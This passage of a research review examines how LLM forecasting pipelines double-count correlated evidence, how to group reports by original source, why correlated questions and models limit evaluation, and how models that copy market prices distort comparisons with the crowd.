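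Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a milder effect in open-weight models on arithmetic problems. They showed each model a proposed answer, then a second message with the same answer. The second message always added less than it would have on its own, and the shortfall was 39–71% of the first message's effect. The models mostly ignored a second message that was identical to the first, which is the right response to a copy. But giving less weight to a different message would be a mistake if the two sources were independent.

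The two studies may disagree because Kawada and Kellis repeated a message from the same tool, while Metales and colleagues attributed the copies to different outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Repetition under several names seems to be more persuasive than repetition from a single source, and reprinted news appears in search results under several names.

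Kawada and Kellis also found that the same evidence affects models differently, because a model more readily accepts an answer it already tends to give. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. In forecasting, a model that learned a laboratory's claim in training might similarly treat an article repeating the claim as independent confirmation, even though the training data and the article both go back to one announcement. The study did not test this.

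Lu and Zhang ran the closest test on real forecasting questions. Their small model gave an average probability of 20% on questions for which it had no articles and 46% on those for which it had three to five. Events that attract more coverage may be more likely to happen, so this gap alone doesn't prove double counting. But Lu and Zhang also added five balanced articles to each question, which supported neither answer. The average forecast rose by 4 percentage points, and by 7 in a version of the pipeline instructed to consider base rates. More coverage therefore raised the forecasts even when it didn't support Yes, though by much less than the 26-point gap between the two groups of questions.

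Newer models can count evidence twice even when they can identify that two reports share a source. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 sets of medical reports in which two publications described the same clinical trial. For each of three sets, the model correctly identified the report from a separate study all ten times it was asked, but gave too much credit to the second publication all five times it was asked to weigh the evidence. On later sets, an instruction to group reports by study reduced this error from four times in five to none. These tests were small and in another field, but they suggest that asking a model whether reports share a source is a poor test of how it will use them.

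### When does "count each source once" help?

An obvious fix to try is telling the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on newer models, using artificial problems with exact answers.

Each problem had a hidden yes/no state and two sources. Each source issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between reports within a source from 0 to 1. They gave the models all these numbers, so the correct probability could be calculated. They scored each model by the squared difference between its answer and the correct probability, which is the avoidable part of the expected Brier score.

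The models answered 2,976 problems with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows how the instruction changed their expected Brier scores, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Correlation within a source | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 | −0.014 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.007 | no clear change |
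| 0.6 | +0.012 | −0.010 | no clear change |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 | no clear change |

Opus and Sol had almost always given the correct probability without help. Because they followed the instruction perfectly, they discarded real evidence whenever the reports were not exact duplicates. The loss was largest at a correlation of 0, where the reports named the same source but had independent errors.

Without the instruction, Haiku overcounted at every level. When the three reports from a source agreed and were fully dependent, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction removed nearly all of this error. At low correlations, though, it discarded more evidence than Haiku had added by overcounting.

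Luna had the opposite problem and stayed too close to the starting probability. It seldom followed the instruction exactly, but at a correlation of 0 its answers moved in the right direction. Haiku and Luna both ran with reasoning off, so they might do better with it on.

The effect of the instruction therefore depends on how the model weighs evidence without it and on how closely the reports are related, and a pipeline's developer seldom knows either. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note stating that copies add nothing and that different original reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models but also removed little of Haiku's overcounting.

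Opus and Sol may not do as well on real news, because no article states its correlation with other articles. When given all the numbers, both models matched the full calculation on all 998 problems. A follow-up test replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description and withheld some of the other numbers. Opus then matched the full calculation on 319 problems and Sol on 435. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the models no longer had everything the calculation needed.

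### Copies that the pipeline makes itself

A pipeline can also count the same evidence more than once after finding it. Many designs have several agents read the same pages and report back, and a supervisor may take their agreement as confirmation.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured how counting the same evidence repeatedly affects uncertainty estimates. Language-model agents read artificial documents and reported a value from them, and a simple statistical method combined the reports as if they were independent. The method's uncertainty interval contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because each extra report narrowed the interval without adding information. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed and drew them from up to 16 separate pieces of evidence.

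Reading a document several times can still correct careless mistakes, but the benefit is limited. In Bara's tests, the agents' reading errors had a correlation of 0.72. By the formula above, any number of such readings would be worth at most 1/0.72, or about 1.4, independent readings.

How a pipeline divides text into records can change how much weight a model gives the evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gave four small open-weight models the same 160 words, either as one record or as four. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

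Part of this effect came from the extra headings and labels around the additional records. When Liu and colleagues kept these the same, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points, and a quarter of the results were too uncertain to rule out zero. In another test, with invented products, splitting one source's text lowered the probability that one of the four models gave, and the order of the records sometimes reversed the effect. So a developer can't correct for the number of records with one fixed adjustment. But a pipeline that splits a laboratory's long announcement into four passages and keeps the maintainers' short reply as one may well give the laboratory too much weight.

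### One programme behind most of the numbers

Double counting can also affect the data a forecaster fits a trend to. Of the 71 quantitative records in Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme.

Costa measures this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the sources' squared shares. METR contributes 0.732², or 0.536, and the other 15 sources bring the total to 0.542. The inverse of that total is 1.85, so the 16 sources are as concentrated as 1.85 sources with equal shares.

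That figure measures only how unevenly the records are distributed. The 52 METR records cover only 26 models, each with one time horizon at a 50% chance of success and one at 80%. Both horizons for a model come from the same fitted curve, so the second adds little independent evidence. Results for 26 models still contain far more information than a result for one, but they share tasks, human completion times and a curve-fitting method, so an error in any of these affects many of them at once. By the formula, if the errors in the 26 models' 50% horizons had a correlation of just 0.1, those horizons would provide as much information about the general level of AI time horizons as about 7.4 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they would provide as much as about three.

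Such shared errors mainly affect the level of the time horizons, so METR's records are still fairly good evidence about the rate of growth.

Costa's percentages describe only this audit, and he does not present them as a criticism of METR. Forecasters also get METR's results indirectly. In April 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project cited METR's time horizons when it moved its forecast for an automated coder. A pipeline that retrieves METR's chart, the new forecast and a news story about the forecast may count one set of measurements three times, even though the documents share little wording.

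### Grouping evidence by its original source

The most promising remedy is to group reports by their original source before the model makes its forecast. On the Kestrel question, the announcement, the agency's story, the reprint, the newsletter and the tracker's row would form one group, and the maintainers' own test would form another.

In a simple test, Metales and colleagues inserted invented claims into real news articles, used software to link the copies, and showed language models only one report from each group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 0.67 to 0.14 when a language model had reworded the copies. For ordinary reprints it fell from 0.57 to 0.09, although that result is partly circular because the same software had identified the reprints. phi4's acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, because repetition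 had made it more likely to accept true claims as well.

Finding the copies is the hard part. A search for matching text found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues then compared the names, dates and figures in two reports, expecting that independent reporting would normally add new ones. This method caught 91% of the reworded articles and wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the pairs in which journalists had written their own stories from the same source, because journalists usually add details. Much AI news is written this way from a laboratory's announcement.

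A few missed copies can undo much of the benefit of removing duplicates. If the software finds each copy 92% of the time and a story has ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy then looks like a second source in the model's input. In practice, misses tend to cluster in particular stories, so the average story's risk is somewhat lower.

Bara proves that no method using only the reports can always distinguish copying from independent confirmation, because both can produce the same words. In his experiments, the output of a method that grouped similar reports changed a lot when the wording changed, but barely at all when the number of original sources changed fourfold. A pipeline therefore needs other information, such as links, agency credits and phrases like "the company said". Tracing sources should be easier for AI benchmarks than for most news,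 because somebody must have run the test. An agent can trace each score to whoever measured it and store that name with the score. None of these studies tested this on AI evidence.

Pipelines should also group evidence by claim rather than by document. Liu and colleagues point out that two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and on separate evidence for another. A journalist who repeats the laboratory's 81% figure may also have asked Kestrel's maintainers when they will publish their own result. A pipeline that deleted the article as a copy would lose the maintainers' answer.

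The pipeline must then decide how much weight to give each group. Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared error of three weighting rules on their artificial problems.

| Correlation within a source | Count every report | Use the earliest report | Use the majority of each source's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
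| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

When the correlation is unknown, taking the majority of a source's reports is the safest of the three rules because it has the smallest worst-case error. The earliest report may be the one that the source's other two contradict. This comparison assumes that each source issues three equally reliable reports, so a majority vote would be a bad rule if a laboratory corrected its first announcement.

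Grouping the reports by source without changing their weights barely reduces error. When Shao and colleagues listed all six reports under source headings, the four models' average error fell by less than 0.002 at every level of correlation. Removing or combining the copies before the model reads them is safer.

A rule that accepts a claim only when two independent sources support it is too strict for forecasting AI progress. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues where half of the true claims came from a single source, the rule accepted only 50% of true claims. It also accepted 57% of copied false claims, because the software failed to detect some of the copying. Many AI results come from a single source, at least at first, so the rule would discard much of the best evidence.

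A partly dependent second source should raise the forecast, but by less than an independent one would. Suppose the maintainers' test agrees with the laboratory's, each is right 65% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Starting from even odds, the two tests together count as 1.53 independent reports and give a probability of 72%. Ignoring the second test would leave the forecast at 65%, and treating the two as independent would give 78%. The correlation is a guess, but a pipeline can repeat the calculation with several values to show how much the forecast depends on it.

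Developers can test for double counting by adding a reworded copy of one article, under another outlet's name, to a saved set of search results and running the forecast several times with and without the copy. If the average probability changes by more than the normal variation between runs, the pipeline is giving weight to the copy.

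## How many independent tests does a set of AI forecasts contain?

Forecasting questions can overlap in the same way as evidence. Many outcomes in AI depend on the overall pace of progress, so a forecaster who predicts fast progress, and is right about that one thing, will look right on all of them.

The formula for correlated sources also applies to questions. If the outcomes of 50 questions have an average correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or 3.2, independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, since even 1,000 would be equivalent to only 3.3. Distinguishing a forecast of 70% from one of 60% takes about 340 independent questions, so no number of questions this correlated would be enough.

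A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and AI systems have a 77% chance of passing each of 50 benchmark thresholds if it is fast and a 23% chance if it is slow. The outcomes would then have a correlation of about 0.3. A set that also included questions about lawsuits and share prices would probably have a lower correlation. At 0.05, 50 questions would amount to about 14 independent tests.

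### Betting on the pace of progress

Paleka and colleagues use a toy model to show that a leaderboard can reward such bets over honest probabilities. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads two thirds of the time and one that lands heads a third of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin many times. Three forecasters each give a probability of heads for every toss of the chosen coin. Heads represents AI systems reaching a milestone, and the secret toss determines whether progress is fast. The table shows the average logarithmic score per toss, where values closer to zero are better.

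| Forecast | Mostly heads | Mostly tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecast of 1/2 has the best average score, but whichever coin is in use, one of the bold forecasters usually does better. With 50 tosses, each bold forecaster would come first in about 44% of contests and the honest one in about 13%. If the tosses were independent and the coin were fair, the honest forecaster would come first about 80% of the time. Even a weak shared cause can have this effect, since the tosses in this model have a correlation of only 0.11.

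Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximize the chance of winning. They doubt that current language models do this, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. But a leaderboard can favour bold bets even if no model makes them on purpose. When 173 bots with different leanings enter a tournament, those whose leanings happen to match that season's outcomes will rank near the top, and their scores will exaggerate their skill.

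Short tournaments are noisy even when the questions' outcomes have no shared cause. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own as-of date. Changing only the resolution dates is not enough, because if every forecast dates from September 2026, a surprising release in October can affect questions that resolve in November and in March. If the correlation of 0.3 applied only within a period, and questions in different periods were uncorrelated, ten periods with five questions each would be worth about 23 independent questions, while 50 questions in one period would be worth about three.

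Real periods would be less independent than that, because AI progress can stay fast for years. Backtests of current models also cover only a little over five months, so most of the periods would have to come from live tests.

### What does averaging remove?

Averaging several forecasts reduces error by a predictable amount. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity for this:

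(m − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²,

where the pᵢ are the individual forecasts, m is their mean and o is the outcome. The Brier score of the mean is the average score of the individual forecasts minus a term for how much they disagree.

The five runs on the invented Kestrel benchmark gave forecasts of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90. If a system reaches 80%, the runs have an average Brier score of 0.160, and their mean forecast has a score of 0.137. If no system does, the two figures are 0.420 and 0.397. Averaging the forecasts lowers the score by 0.023 either way. Shifting all five forecasts by the same amount wouldn't change this reduction, so averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share.

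The same reasoning shows why extra runs soon stop helping. Alur and colleagues lowered their Brier score from 0.1182 with one run to 0.1140 by averaging ten. Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine tenths of the penalty for random variation, which implies a total penalty of about 0.0047. Even an unlimited number of runs would score about 0.1135. For the GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested, ten runs lowered the score from 0.152 to 0.142, and the limit would be about 0.141. The remaining score comes partly from real uncertainty about the events and partly from error that all the runs share.

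### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models helps only if their errors differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all without search, for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors (probability minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, slightly less than the 1.3 that Spiro reports.

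This correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share, because part of each error comes from chance in the outcome. Two forecasters who give slightly different probabilities near 50% for every toss of a fair coin have almost perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a real mistake. Still, much of the models' error seems to have been avoidable, since the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models.

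The models also all gave probabilities of Yes that were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average and by an average of 25 points on 24 technology questions. But in the CUSP test, models expected AI advances to come later than they did, so it is unclear which way a shared bias would shift forecasts of AI progress.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 94 questions that resolved after all their training cutoffs, again without search. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. When Douven used a weighted average instead, with weights fitted to the models' forecasts on earlier questions, the score improved to 0.241. A model's weight depended more on how much its errors differed from the other models' errors than on its accuracy.

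Much of that gain may come from hedging. Douven also found a formula that uses only two of the models, σ(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ is Gemini Pro's forecast, p₂ is Claude Haiku's and σ is the logistic function. It scored 0.243, almost as well as the weights for all 15 models. But p₁ − p₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, and it may score well mainly because this range rules out confident mistakes.

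Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic provide better evidence for mixing models. The models they tested read material from a search before forecasting 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. The researchers tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

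Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving it out of the combination lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

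Combining models doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that in a tournament to predict the success of new ventures, combining 20 models was less accurate than using the best one alone. But developers seldom know in advance which model will be best.

Letting models discuss their forecasts also seems to help only when the models are different. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that accuracy improved when three different models reviewed each other's forecasts, but not when three copies of the same model did.

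Tests outside forecasting suggest that shared errors could become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

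### Copying the crowd

A model can match human forecasters by copying their forecast, which adds no information. Since May 2023, Manifold users have been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can pick up such market prices in training or through search, which makes comparing it with the crowd circular.

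ForecastBench gives models market prices on its Tournament leaderboard and withholds them on its Baseline leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked first among the models on market questions. The prices it received were about ten days old, so it would have done better by copying current ones.

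ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the price. *The copier line* reports that their median Brier Index score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models did slightly worse than the price they were given.

A model that can search the web may find a market price that the prompt leaves out, so Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market websites in a backtest on ForecastBench's market questions.

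| Information used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, copied | 0.096 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |

Providing the market price reduced the measured gain from search from 0.031 to 0.028. More importantly, it made a model that could not search look much better, and this help would disappear on the many AI milestones that have no active market.

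### Measuring the improvement over the crowd

Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the crowd forecast openly and measuring how much they improve on it. The simplest measure is the market's Brier score minus the model's. But *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, shows that when all models answer the same questions, this measure ranks them the same way as their Brier scores, because it subtracts every score from the same number. A model that copies the price gets zero and ranks above an independent forecaster who is slightly less accurate than the market but knows something that traders don't.

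A better test is whether combining the forecast with the price improves on the price alone. On 1,610 questions from active markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. A weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106. The system added information even though it was less accurate than the market. This was also a backtest, so leaked outcomes may account for some of the gain.

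The Vaticinus preprint measures how much a forecast raises the probability of what happened, once the price is known. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the typical gain from a leading model was equivalent to raising that probability from 50% to 50.05%, and newer models did no better. The gain from superforecasters was equivalent to raising it from 50% to about 55%.

The human figure is much less certain, because it comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round. Outside developers' systems, which could do their own research, seemed to add somewhat more than the standard models. That would fit Alur and colleagues' results, but Vaticinus calls its own finding fragile.

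### When people and markets rely on models

Pipelines that copy a market price can also make traders more confident in that price. Suppose a market price implies a 60% chance that Kestrel will score 80%, and ten pipelines read the price and publish forecasts close to it. A trader who treats these forecasts as independent becomes more confident in the price, although nobody has found new evidence. An error in the price could then persist until the question resolves, and comparing the pipelines with the market would not reveal it because they would agree.

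There is little evidence on whether this happens. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the forecasts that language models later gave, but this could be because both were close to the truth. After controlling for outcomes, Spiro estimated that the crowd closed 2.3% of its gap with the models (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

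The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first forecasts made from February 2023 onwards, when chatbots were still new. It therefore provides little evidence about forecasters in 2026.

Financial markets offer an indirect sign of influence. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that GPT-4's ability to predict share returns from company news declined as more people adopted language models. One explanation is that traders now use models to read the news, so prices reflect it sooner. If so, reliance on models would make prices better informed and leave each model with less information to add to them.

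The evidence of possible harm comes from simulations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which ten copies of a small Llama model traded on the answers to quiz questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent traders. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using 40 copies did not help. Errors from different small models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten different models would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which AI traders became worse at combining their information as the problem grew more complex.

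A pipeline can avoid adding to this loop by making one forecast before it retrieves any market price or published forecast, then a second with the price included. Publishing both would show other forecasters how much the market price changed the forecast.
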